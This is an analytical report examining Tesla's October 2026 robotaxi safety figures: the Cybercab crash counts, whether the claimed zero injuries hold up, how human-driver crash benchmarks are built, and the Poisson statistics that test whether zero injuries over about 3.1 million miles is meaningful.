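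So far, the driverless crash rate looks lower in September than in August, although Motorhead presents the two months as part of a worsening trend. Motorhead counts nine driverless crashes in August and six in September. Judging by the growth of Tesla's published totals, the driverless fleet drove roughly 470,000 miles in August and a little over a million in September. That is about one crash every 50,000 miles in August, close to the rate with monitors aboard, and about one every 175,000 in September. The monthly crash counts are small, and late reports could still raise them.

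### The eight Cybercab crashes

The count of eight Cybercab crashes, which Electrek first reported on 16 November, comes from the same federal release. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening document of an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car, dates the start of commercial service to 3 September. The release covers reports filed up to about mid-October, so the eight crashes probably happened within about six weeks and should all fall within the period of Tesla's safety report. News sites described them as crashes in the two months after the launch, but that is roughly the time between the launch and the release of the data.

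AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese car site, divides the eight crashes into two groups. Four happened at low speed in driverless service in Austin and caused no injuries. The other four happened in September and involved test cars with steering wheels and a human supervisor. Tesla withheld the written accounts of those four. The table combines this division with details from Loynds, who describes four crashes so closely that he must have used written accounts. These are almost certainly the driverless crashes, since Tesla withheld the accounts of the others.

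| Cybercab crash | Date in 2026 | Mode | Speed | Reported injury | Within the report's dates? | Unsupervised miles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin: hit a pothole | 3 September to mid-October | Driverless | 5 mph | None | Yes | Yes |
| Austin: another car hit it in a parking lot | 3 September to mid-October | Driverless | About 5 mph or less | None | Yes | Yes |
| Austin: another vehicle ran into its rear in traffic | 3 September to mid-October | Driverless | About 5 mph or less | None | Yes | Yes |
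| Austin: crossed a sidewalk and drove off the kerb | 3 September to mid-October | Driverless | 3 mph | None | Yes | Yes |
| Austin: no description | September | Test driver | 5 mph | Minor, with hospital visit | Yes | No |
| Lehi, Utah: hit an SUV | September | Test driver | 11 mph | No hospital visit, possibly a minor injury | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia: collision with a passenger car | September | Test driver | 53 mph | Unknown | Yes | No |
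| Tampa: no description | September | Test driver | Unknown | Property damage only | Yes | No |

The fifth row is the least certain. Loynds reports a 5 mph crash in Austin with a minor injury and a hospital visit, but doesn't say whether a test driver was aboard. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, on the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports that both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver. AutoPro states that the driverless crashes hurt nobody, which also suggests that the injury happened in a test. But 5 mph is not a high speed, and the driverless car that hit the pothole was also traveling at 5 mph. If the pothole crash is the one Loynds describes, Tesla would have a driverless injury in Austin as well.

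It is also unclear whether the Philadelphia row describes a crash that drew attention in October. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that a Cybercab had lost its driver-side door panel and that fault was still unknown. Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis in Philadelphia, so a human should have been supervising the car. The crash falls outside the October report either way.

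If the table is right, the Cybercab crashes don't contradict the zeros in Tesla's report. In two of the four driverless cases, another driver hit the Cybercab. In the other two, the Cybercab drove over a pothole and off a kerb, which is some evidence of how well it senses the road surface, but nobody was hurt. The injuries happened in tests, which Tesla can fairly leave out of a report on unsupervised miles. But the report doesn't mention that test versions of the car in its videos crashed in four cities in September.

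### Whether the zeros hold

The strongest evidence against the injury count is a Model Y crash in Dallas in September 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online registry of incidents, quotes report 13781-17015 to NHTSA. The car was driving straight near a work zone with two riders when it went over a pothole at about 29 mph. One customer "alleged they sought medical care", and the report classifies the injury as minor with hospitalisation.

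This is very likely the driverless September crash in Motorhead's count, which involved an injury that required hospitalisation, although Motorhead doesn't give the city. Tesla offered driverless rides in Dallas, so the crash seems to fall within both the dates and the scope of its report. The crash was in the November release, so Tesla had probably filed it with NHTSA before publishing the zeros.

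Tesla could defend its count of zero in several ways. "Alleged" suggests that Tesla had only the customer's word, and the company may count only injuries it has confirmed. It may also count only injuries from collisions with another vehicle, a person or an object, and not regard hitting a pothole as a collision. Or it may count only crashes that the police recorded, to match the police data on human drivers. That rule would make some sense, because the police rarely hear about a passenger's sore back after a pothole, so such injuries are missing from the data on human drivers too.

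Each of these rules should be stated next to the number, but DoNews gives none of them. It says only, in Chinese, that no people were injured. Tesla itself reported that a passenger had a minor injury, which counts under both that wording and the researchers' definition of an any-injury crash. The claim of zero injuries is therefore most likely false as a plain statement, though it could still be true under a narrower definition, if Tesla's page contains one that DoNews left out.

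The other two zeros, for airbag deployments and for crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, look more credible. None of the driverless crashes described in the coverage involves any of these, and the low speeds make zero airbag deployments believable. Both kinds of crash fall under the five-day rule, so any that Tesla reported before about mid-October should have been in the November release. The airbag count still depends on whether Tesla includes airbags in other vehicles. In the June crash in Austin, an SUV hit another car before hitting the waiting robotaxi, and that first impact could have set off an airbag even if none deployed in the Tesla.

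## The estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had

Tesla's estimate of nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments is based on police data, but DoNews doesn't say which area, years or types of road the data cover. Tesla may well explain its method on its own page. Without that explanation, the best test is to calculate the crash rates that would produce those figures and check whether they are believable for human drivers in Texas and Florida.

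The implied rates are about 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles, but Tesla presumably rounded both counts to whole numbers. The estimate of nine injury crashes could have been between 8.5 and 9.5 before rounding, which puts the injury rate between 2.7 and 3.1. Rounding has a proportionally larger effect on the four airbag deployments, so that rate could be between 1.1 and 1.5.

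### How to build a human benchmark

To build a human benchmark, researchers divide the crashes that police recorded in an area by an official estimate of the miles driven there, usually called vehicle miles travelled. The hard part is making both numbers cover the same driving, and choosing driving that resembles what the robotaxis did.

Waymo publishes benchmarks for five areas and explains how it makes them. It starts from state crash records and mileage for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. It then weights the result by where its taxis drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. If Waymo drove a fifth of its miles downtown, the downtown crash rate would get a fifth of the weight, even if ordinary drivers did only a twentieth of their driving there.

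A national average is easier to find but is a poor benchmark for a taxi service in a few cities. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, a 2023 paper on the figures Tesla publishes for private owners, points to differences in driving environment, vehicle age and the definition of a crash. It also notes that crashes the public doesn't report distort most benchmarks.

Tesla's injury-crash rate for human drivers seems to come from local data. About 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a police-reported crash of any kind across the United States in 2022, according to Waymo, and most such crashes damage only property. Tesla's rate for injury crashes alone is 2.9, which is too high for a national average, even with a generous allowance for unreported injuries. If Tesla did use city data, it made a better choice than on its older FSD (Supervised) page, where it compares its customers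 with a US average.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A benchmark can also use the wrong units. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. They had one crash in 200 total miles, so the crash rate is one per 200 miles. But two vehicles crashed in those 200 miles, so the rate of crashed vehicles is one per 100 miles.

Now suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car. The company counts only its own miles, so its rate is one crash per 100 miles. That is twice the human rate of one crash per 200 miles, even though the robotaxi did as well as the two human drivers. The fair comparison is therefore with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers.

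Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles makes a large difference. American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles in 2022, when vehicles drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash count is an easy mistake because official summaries often list crashes, and it makes a robotaxi company look worse by understating the human rate. If Tesla made this mistake, its estimate of nine should be about 16. The Chinese phrase in DoNews' brief means "injury crashes", but people use it loosely for both counts, so it doesn't show which one Tesla used.

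### Tesla's rates beside Waymo's benchmarks

The table shows the human benchmarks that Waymo publishes with its data through June 2026. Each cell gives the crash rate per million miles and, in brackets, the number of crashes at that rate over 3.1 million miles. Tesla's own figures are 2.9 (9) for injuries and 1.3 (4) for airbags.

| Area | Any-injury crash | Airbag in any vehicle | Airbag in the company's own vehicle |
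|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 3.25 (10.1) | 2.32 (7.2) | 1.95 (6.0) |
| Phoenix | 1.95 (6.0) | 1.32 (4.1) | 0.92 (2.9) |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 (7.7) | 1.23 (3.8) | 1.00 (3.1) |
| San Francisco | 6.71 (20.8) | 1.93 (6.0) | 1.13 (3.5) |
| Atlanta | 6.44 (20.0) | 2.77 (8.6) | Not published |
| All five | 3.77 (11.7) | 1.61 (5.0) | 1.06 (3.3) |

The injury rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so the choice of city can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The average in the bottom row is a poor guide for Tesla because over half of the injury crashes in it come from San Francisco, where Tesla has no permit to run driverless taxis.

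Austin is the only area in the table where Tesla runs driverless cars, and it accounts for most of Tesla's recent mileage. Lambert reports 438,000 driverless miles in Austin for the week ending 18 October and 558,000 across all cities in Tesla's best week. If those figures describe the same week, Austin had nearly 80% of the miles. Its share over the whole period is unknown.

Tesla's estimate of nine crashes is slightly below the ten that Waymo's Austin benchmark would give. Tesla probably did not confuse crashes with crashed vehicles, since that would have produced a figure nearer six. There is also little reason to accuse Tesla of inflating the human crash rate. The table has no comparable rates for Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando or Tampa, and if human drivers in those cities crash less often than in Austin, nine may be almost exactly right.

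### Which airbags the four includes

The airbag estimate is harder to explain. Tesla estimates four crashes, but Waymo's Austin benchmark would give seven with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, or six if only the company's own vehicle counts. Even if Austin had 80% of the miles and human drivers in the other cities never set off an airbag, the benchmark would give nearly six crashes under the broader definition and nearly five under the narrower one.

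Tesla must therefore have used a lower airbag rate for Austin than Waymo does, unless Austin's share of the miles was much smaller earlier in the year. Tesla might have averaged over a wider area, with more suburbs and fewer busy junctions. But that should have lowered the injury estimate as well, and it is only about a tenth below Waymo's. Some police records may also leave the airbag field blank, and the two companies may treat those blanks differently. This is speculation, and only the details of Tesla's method could confirm it.

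The narrower of the two definitions fits slightly better because it leaves the smaller gap. But the evidence is weak, because in the average of all five areas, Tesla's four falls almost halfway between the two.

The definition matters most if Tesla used one for the human estimate and another for its own count. If the estimate of four crashes counts airbags in any vehicle, while Tesla's count of zero includes only airbags in its own cars, the comparison is unfair to the human drivers. In the table, crashes with an airbag in the driver's own vehicle are about 60% to 85% of those with an airbag in any vehicle, so the matching human estimate would be about three instead of four. For a robotaxi, the difference can be much larger. In Waymo's driverless crashes, an airbag deploys in some vehicle about six times as often as in the Waymo itself, so a company that counts only its own airbags could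 leave out most of the airbag crashes its cars are in.

Waymo's data also provides a human estimate for Tesla's third zero, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which DoNews doesn't give. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering its 271.3 million miles would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 65 that injured a cyclist. At the same rates, human drivers would have had about one pedestrian crash and 0.7 cyclist crashes in 3.1 million miles, fewer than two in total. The figure for Tesla's cities could well be lower, because Waymo drives a lot in San Francisco, where more people walk and cycle. Tesla's zero also covers collisions that hurt nobody, and including those would raise the human figure somewhat. Zero is therefore much closer to the expected human figure for pedestrian and cyclist collisions than it is for injuries in general.

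### Injuries that never reach the police

Unreported crashes make human drivers look safer in police data than they are, which makes Tesla look worse by comparison. The usual correction uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the police count of injury crashes by 0.68, the share that is reported, raises it by 47%.

Waymo includes this correction in its injury benchmarks. Without it, the Austin rate would fall from 3.25 to 2.2 crashes per million miles, and the number of crashes expected over Tesla's distance would fall from ten to seven. Tesla's estimate of nine is closer to ten than to seven, so Tesla probably made a similar correction. It could instead have used uncorrected data from a more dangerous set of streets.

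The 32% is itself a rough estimate that combines studies of police and insurance records with a national telephone survey. Waymo concedes that reporting may differ from city to city and that the margin of error is difficult to calculate. For airbag crashes, no estimate of under-reporting exists, so Waymo makes no correction. People are less likely to leave a crash unreported if it set off an airbag, because the car usually needs expensive repairs. Still, some of these crashes go unreported, so any estimate of airbag crashes from police data is probably a little too low.

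The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, removed robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police and left the human figures unchanged. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged, and judged that only 22% were likely to have been reported to the police. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, they treated the crash as one the police would probably not have recorded.

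The two methods cover different periods but give nearly the same answer for Waymo. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo found 82% fewer. This agreement makes the 32% correction more credible. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless cars and humans have, takes a third approach. It calculates the result under both a strict and a loose rule for which crashes the police would hear about, and the true answer should lie between the two.

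Whichever method Tesla chose, it has to count its own crashes by the same rule as human drivers' crashes. In September, a passenger in Dallas reportedly sought medical care after a robotaxi hit a pothole. Waymo counts an injury crash whenever the federal report alleges an injury, even a minor one, so by its rules Tesla's count would be one. The IIHS method might exclude this crash, depending on whether the passenger's injury seemed serious enough for a police report. Tesla would then have to compare its count of zero with a human figure that isn't corrected for unreported injuries. If Tesla raised the human figure to include those injuries but left out its own passenger because the police never recorded the crash, the comparison would be biased in its favour.

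### Night driving, street choice and speed

The hours of service favour Tesla, because its taxis carried no passengers between midnight and 6 a.m. in October, while police data covers the whole day. Waymo cites research by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. A benchmark for daytime and evening driving would therefore be lower than the all-day average. Waymo doesn't adjust for this, because the official mileage it uses is an annual average with no breakdown by hour. The effect is probably modest, since people do little of their driving in those hours.

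Where the taxis drive could bias the estimate in either direction. If Tesla used a county average and its taxis worked mostly downtown, the estimate is too low, because the taxis drove on more dangerous streets than the average driver does. But Tesla's zone in Austin had grown large, and a county average would be too high if the taxis drove mostly in quiet suburbs. Waymo's adjustment can't be applied directly to Tesla, because it reflects the streets that Waymo's customers travel on. To allow a similar adjustment, Tesla would need to publish its own mileage by district, as Waymo does.

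The speed and type of road also affect the estimate. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because cars don't turn across traffic and pedestrians don't cross. If Tesla's benchmark included freeway driving but its taxis rarely used freeways, the estimate for human drivers would be too low. But human drivers also use fast suburban roads, where a collision is more likely to injure someone or set off an airbag. If Tesla's taxis avoided those roads, a benchmark that included them would be too high. Tesla could largely resolve this by separating the miles by road type and speed limit.

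### Newer cars and better drivers

Police data includes old cars with worn brakes and no automatic emergency braking, while every Robotaxi is fairly new. Even with a person driving, a new Model Y should crash less often than the average car. Comparing Robotaxis with all cars therefore attributes some of the benefit of a newer car to the software.

Insurance claims give an idea of how much less often people crash in newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used two human benchmarks, one for all drivers and one for drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newer cars. Over a distance in which the average driver has 100 injury claims, Waymo would therefore have 8 and drivers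 of newer cars would have 80, about 20% fewer than average. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%, which by the same calculation gives drivers of newer cars about 14% fewer claims than average.

These figures are rough because small rounding differences in the percentages change the result a lot. People who buy new cars may also differ from other drivers in age or income, so their cars may be only part of the reason they crash less. Still, a benchmark based on newer cars would clearly be lower, which would make Tesla's advantage smaller.

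The average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Whether they belong in the benchmark depends on what the comparison is for. A city that wants to know how robotaxis would change the number of injuries on its streets should include them, because they are part of the traffic that robotaxis would replace. A passenger choosing between a Robotaxi and a sober taxi driver learns much less from it.

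A benchmark for sober and attentive drivers would have to be lower, but nobody can calculate a reliable one from public data. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but there is no good local figure for how many miles people drive drunk. In other research, Waymo models an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it can't turn that model into a crash rate for the same reason. Waymo also finds no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers that covers all the outcomes it measures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a narrower study by Chen and Shladover (2024), which compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

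Some of these biases overlap. Drunk driving is one reason nights are dangerous, so anyone who removed both drunk drivers and late-night miles would have to avoid subtracting the same crashes twice.

### How far the nine can move

Collecting more human crash data would hardly make the estimate more precise. Waymo shows that once the human side of a comparison covers more than 100 million miles, adding more miles barely changes the margin of error, and human driving in any large American city easily exceeds that total. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate of nine crashes comes from the choices made in calculating it.

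Two of those choices can change the estimate substantially: whether to include unreported injury crashes, and whether to compare Tesla's fleet with all cars or only newer ones. Both options are defensible in each case. If Tesla's estimate of nine crashes includes unreported ones and covers all cars, counting only police-reported crashes would multiply it by 0.68, and counting only newer cars would multiply it by about 0.8.

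| Expected injury crashes over 3.1 million miles | All cars | Newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Including unreported crashes | 9 | 7.2 |
| Police-reported crashes only | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Both changes together reduce Tesla's estimate from nine crashes to five. But if the nine covers only police-reported crashes, it belongs in the bottom row, and the human estimate including unreported crashes rises to 13 for all cars, or between 10 and 11 for newer ones. The Dallas injury counts against Tesla in the top row but might not in the bottom row.

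## What zero injuries in about 3.1 million miles can show

If Tesla's figures are all correct, its taxis hurt nobody and set off no airbags in about 3.1 million miles, over which human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments. Tesla could still have been lucky, because most human drivers also go years without hurting anyone. How plausible that is depends on how often human drivers would cover the same distance without an injury crash.

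### The chance of a zero count

Statisticians usually model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the average is known and the events are independent of each other. Waymo uses it for its own crash rates. The formula for a count of zero is easy to derive. Divide the distance into 3.1 million stretches of one mile each. If human drivers have nine injury crashes on average, the chance of one in any given mile is 9 in 3.1 million, or about 0.000003. The chance of getting through that mile safely is 1 minus that number. To get the chance of a clean record over the whole distance, multiply the result by itself 3.1 million times, which gives about 0.00012. Dividing the road into even shorter stretches barely changes the answer, which approaches

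chance of zero = e^(−expected count)

where e is about 2.718. With nine injury crashes expected, human drivers would have none about once in 8,100 attempts. With four airbag deployments expected, they would have none about once in 55 attempts (a probability of 0.018). For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo's benchmarks give about 1.8 injury crashes over this distance, so human drivers would have none about one time in six. That zero is therefore weak evidence.

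Multiplying the injury and airbag probabilities together would be wrong, because many of the crashes that injure someone also set off an airbag. If the taxis had injury crashes at the human rate, the probability of zero injuries would be 0.00012. This is not the probability that Robotaxi is no safer than human drivers. But it is small enough to make luck a poor explanation for zero injuries, if the premises are right.

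### How high the true injury rate could be

A fleet that injures someone every two million miles on average would often have no injuries over 3.1 million miles, so a count of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. It can still put an upper limit on the rate. By convention, this limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing no injuries would be 5%. That probability is e^(−expected count), which equals 0.05 when the expected count is 2.996, and statisticians round this to three. Under the resulting "rule of three", if no injuries occur in a given number of miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by those miles.

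For Tesla the limit is 3 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.97 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's estimate for human drivers implies 2.9 per million, so the taxis' injury rate would be at least two thirds lower. The limit for airbag deployments is also 0.97, but the human rate is only 1.3, so the minimum reduction would be only about a quarter.

This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the high side. Researchers often use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side and replaces the three with 3.7. The minimum reductions then fall to 59% for injuries and 8% for airbags, though the true reductions could be much larger.

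### The argument over 380,000 miles

In July, Live in the Future's unsigned article *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* had already applied this test to Elluswamy's claim of "zero notable incidents" over that distance. It used a human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles from an earlier Waymo study. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 35% chance of having none. By the article's calculation, Tesla needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to pass the 95% test.

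That criticism was right. Tesla's own October estimate for human drivers gives almost the same result, with 1.1 injury crashes expected and a 33% chance of none. But the article's forecast that Tesla might reach 1.08 million miles by November was too slow. The calculation covered the full distance at an estimated 70,000 miles a week, although Tesla had already driven a third of it. The fleet also grew quickly afterward. When Tesla announced one million miles on 3 September, the chance of no injury crashes at the human rate had fallen to 5.5%. Tesla must have passed the article's threshold of 1.08 million miles within days.

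The objection that Waymo had driven much further was weaker, because Waymo's total has no bearing on whether Tesla's taxis are safer than human drivers. DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026) quotes the columnist Liam Denning, who compared 380,000 miles to getting to the end of a driveway and pointed out that it was less than 0.2% of Waymo's total. Whether Tesla's taxis are safer depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had and how far below that number Tesla's count is. Waymo illustrates this with a school district where 30% of students fail an exam. In a class of 20, ten failures could be chance, but one failure is few enough to show that the class did better than the district. Tesla's 3.1 million miles are enough for a conclusion about injuries, even though they were only about 1% of Waymo's total.

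Elluswamy also argued in July that the record showed cars could drive safely without lidar (laser sensors), radar or high-definition maps. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that cameras alone may be enough to roughly match human drivers, but that safety then stops improving too early. The absence of injuries in the October report does little to settle this, because the relevant comparison is with Waymo. At Waymo's injury-crash rate in Austin, 0.52 per million miles, a fleet would average 1.6 injury crashes in 3.1 million miles and would have none about one time in five. Tesla's upper limit of 0.97 per million miles is nearly twice Waymo's rate. Tesla's taxis could therefore be safer than Waymo's or considerably less safe.

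### Serious injuries and deaths

The rarer an event is, the more miles it takes for a count of zero to be informative. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police record an incapacitating injury or a death. By its benchmarks, human drivers have about 0.21 such crashes per million miles, which comes to 0.66 over Tesla's distance. Human drivers would have no such crash over that distance about half the time. The last column of the table uses the rule of three to give the distance Tesla would have to drive without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate for that event is below the human rate.

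| Event | Expected from human drivers in 3.1 million miles | Chance they would have none | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-injury crash | 9 | 0.01% | 1.0 million |
| Airbag deployment | 4 | 1.8% | 2.3 million |
| Crash injuring a pedestrian or cyclist | 1.8 | 16% | 5 million |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.66 | 52% | 14 million |
| Death | 0.04 | 96% | 240 million |

Waymo faced the same problem in Atlanta. After 5.4 million miles there, Waymo (2026) reported statistically significant reductions of 94% in airbag crashes and 86% in injury crashes. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and they would have none 30% of the time. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, but human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of doing the same.

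Tesla may soon have enough miles for this test. If all 10 million miles that Kothari reports as of 2 December were unsupervised, human drivers would average about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, with a 12% chance of none. At its autumn growth rate, the fleet would pass 14 million miles before the end of December.

Comparing death rates would take far more than 3.1 million miles. American drivers cover around 80 million miles for every death, according to an article by Zipper (2026) quoted on DSHR's Blog. At that rate, human drivers would have a 96% chance of covering 3.1 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, gave the first well-known account of this problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers.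 A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The figure in the table, 240 million, is lower because the table assumes a slightly higher death rate for human drivers.

Both figures assume a fleet that kills nobody, but even a fleet with half the human death rate would have one or two deaths in 240 million miles. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that this is a higher death rate than the human average. But at the average human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 1.6, and two or more would occur by chance almost half the time. The two crashes can't show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University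 estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

### One or two injuries, or a lower benchmark

Tesla's injury count may be one rather than zero, because of the pothole crash in Dallas. The chance of exactly one crash is the chance of zero multiplied by the expected count, so with nine expected, human drivers would have one injury crash or none about once in 800 attempts at the same distance. One injury raises the distance needed to pass the 95% test from about 1.0 million miles to 1.6 million, and Tesla has driven more than that. Live in the Future therefore exaggerates when it suggests that a single incident "resets the clock".

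| Case | Expected injury crashes | Actual injury crashes | Chance human drivers would do as well | Minimum reduction at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's figures | 9 | 0 | 0.01% | 67% |
| One injury crash | 9 | 1 | 0.1% | 47% |
| Two injury crashes | 9 | 2 | 0.6% | 30% |
| Three injury crashes | 9 | 3 | 2% | 14% |
| Benchmark cut by half | 4.5 | 0 | 1% | 33% |
| Benchmark cut by half, one injury crash | 4.5 | 1 | 6% | None |

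The count would be two if the Cybercab injury in Austin happened in driverless service, but Webtekno reports that it happened in a test. A count that includes test crashes should also include test miles, which Tesla hasn't published. Adding both Cybercab injury crashes to the Dallas one without those miles therefore overstates the injury rate. Even so, human drivers would have three or fewer injury crashes over the same distance only 2% of the time.

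The same check works if the earlier supervised miles in Austin are added to the driverless miles from all the cities. Motorhead counts two injury crashes with monitors aboard, and outside estimates put the supervised mileage up to mid-January at about 800,000. Adding the Dallas crash makes three injury crashes in 3.9 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 11 over that distance, and would have three or fewer about 0.4% of the time. However, the monitors may have prevented some injuries in the earlier miles, so the low count can't be credited entirely to the software.

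A lower benchmark would weaken Tesla's case more. If it is halved, Tesla still passes the test with no injury crashes, though it fails with one. But the lower benchmark and the one crash may not belong together, because the Dallas injury might not count if the benchmark covers only police-reported crashes. Compared with newer cars, Tesla passes whether or not the benchmark includes unreported injuries. For police-reported crashes only, the expected count is 4.9, and human drivers would have no injury crashes 0.7% of the time. If unreported injuries are included, the expected count is 7.2, and human drivers would have one injury crash or none 0.6% of the time.

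The benchmark could be lower still if the comparison is with taxi drivers, as DSHR's Blog argues it should be. It cites a 2006 study in which New York's taxi and livery drivers had crash rates a third below those of other drivers. Reducing Tesla's estimate by a third leaves six expected injury crashes, in which case human drivers would have one or none 1.7% of the time. Hunter College researchers published a much larger difference in July 2026 but withdrew their analysis within days because of discrepancies in the data. It had put the city's for-hire drivers at about 14 times safer than its average driver, which would make Tesla's zero injuries almost useless as evidence.

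Empty seats also lower the expected number of injuries. Koopman assumes that robotaxis and ordinary taxis both carry one passenger for half their miles and none for the other half. Counting the taxi's driver, that averages half a person aboard the robotaxi and one and a half aboard the taxi, so identical crashes would hurt a third as many occupants in the robotaxi. Injury crashes would fall by less than two thirds, because people outside the car get hurt too. But part of the advantage over human drivers could come from empty seats rather than better driving. Live in the Future adds that Tesla's zones in several new cities were in quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre, which would lower the benchmark further.

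Tesla's airbag result is much less secure. If human drivers would be expected to have two airbag deployments instead of four, they would have none 14% of the time. If four is right, a single Tesla deployment would raise the chance of human drivers doing as well to 9%. But if Waymo's Austin benchmark of about seven is closer to the truth, Tesla's zero is strong evidence that its cars have fewer deployments than human drivers, who would have none only 0.1% of the time.

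### Changing software and a new car

Tesla can change its software while the miles accumulate without invalidating the comparison with human drivers. The Poisson calculation depends only on the total expected number of injuries, so the upper limit applies to the average injury rate over the 3.1 million miles, not to the rate for the software in use on the last day alone.

How much the record shows about the latest software version depends on how long Tesla had been using it. At the fleet's growth rate, the last four weeks account for about half of the miles. If Tesla installed the version at the start of those weeks, human drivers would be expected to have had 4.5 injury crashes over the same distance, and the zero would show only that the version reduced injury crashes by at least a third. If Tesla installed it two weeks before the end, it had driven only about 900,000 miles. The chance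 of no injury crashes over that distance at the human rate is 7%, which is too high to pass the test. Earlier miles are still evidence about the latest version if the update changed little, but the statistics don't measure how much weight to give them.

The Cybercab's record is probably even shorter. If it drove about 200,000 of the miles, human drivers would average 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, and more than half the time they would have none. Even if it drove half of the miles added since Electrek reported the one-million total in September, its record of zero injuries would only just pass the test.

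Cars that share software may also crash in clusters, which the Poisson model doesn't allow for. A bad update, or a flooded road that the software misjudges, could cause several crashes in a day. If injury crashes always came in threes, a fleet that averaged three injury crashes per 3.1 million miles would average one cluster over that distance, and its chance of having no injury crashes would be 37% instead of 5%. Injury crashes are unlikely to cluster that neatly, but any clustering makes the upper limit too low.

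### Publishing while the count is zero

A company can choose to publish while its record is still clean, but this affects the significance test less than one might expect. The injury count can't fall, so a fleet with no injuries after 3.1 million miles also had none at any earlier point, and a zero becomes less likely the longer the company waits. If the fleet had injury crashes at the human rate, it would have only a 5% chance of reaching the 95% threshold with a clean record, regardless of when the company then published.

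The timing of publication distorts the size of the advantage. A fleet as safe as Waymo's in Austin would have an injury crash about every two million miles. If its operator published results just before the first one, it could advertise 100% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although the true reduction was about 80%.

Choosing the start date after seeing the record would be a more serious problem. A fleet that averages one injury crash per million miles has about a 77% chance of going 3.1 million miles without one at some point in its first 30 million. Tesla doesn't seem to have chosen its date this way, because its count starts when it began removing the safety monitors. The comparison stays fair only if Tesla keeps that start date and counts any later injuries. At the rate Tesla uses for human drivers, they would have about 29 injury crashes in 10 million miles, so the robotaxis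 could have a handful of injuries by then and still have a much better record.

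## What the collision-avoidance videos can show

The videos on Tesla's page show Cybercabs braking for vehicles from Waymo and Avride. Published accounts don't give the street, the date, the speed of either vehicle, or the distance between them when the Cybercab began to brake. DoNews's brief doesn't mention the videos. Neither Waymo nor Avride seems to have replied in public.

Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the Cybercab didn't join Tesla's Dallas fleet until November. Any Cybercabs shown in public service in the October videos must therefore have been filmed in Austin, in the seven weeks after 3 September. Videos of test cars could come from elsewhere.

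Two other encounters in Austin are better documented, though neither is among Tesla's October videos. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a clip that an influencer called TslaChan posted on X in February. A Waymo turns onto the road, appears to cross the yellow lines, and comes towards a driverless Robotaxi, which swerves. TslaChan said the Robotaxi had detected the Waymo early. Waymo didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a standoff in which a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck.

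### Avride

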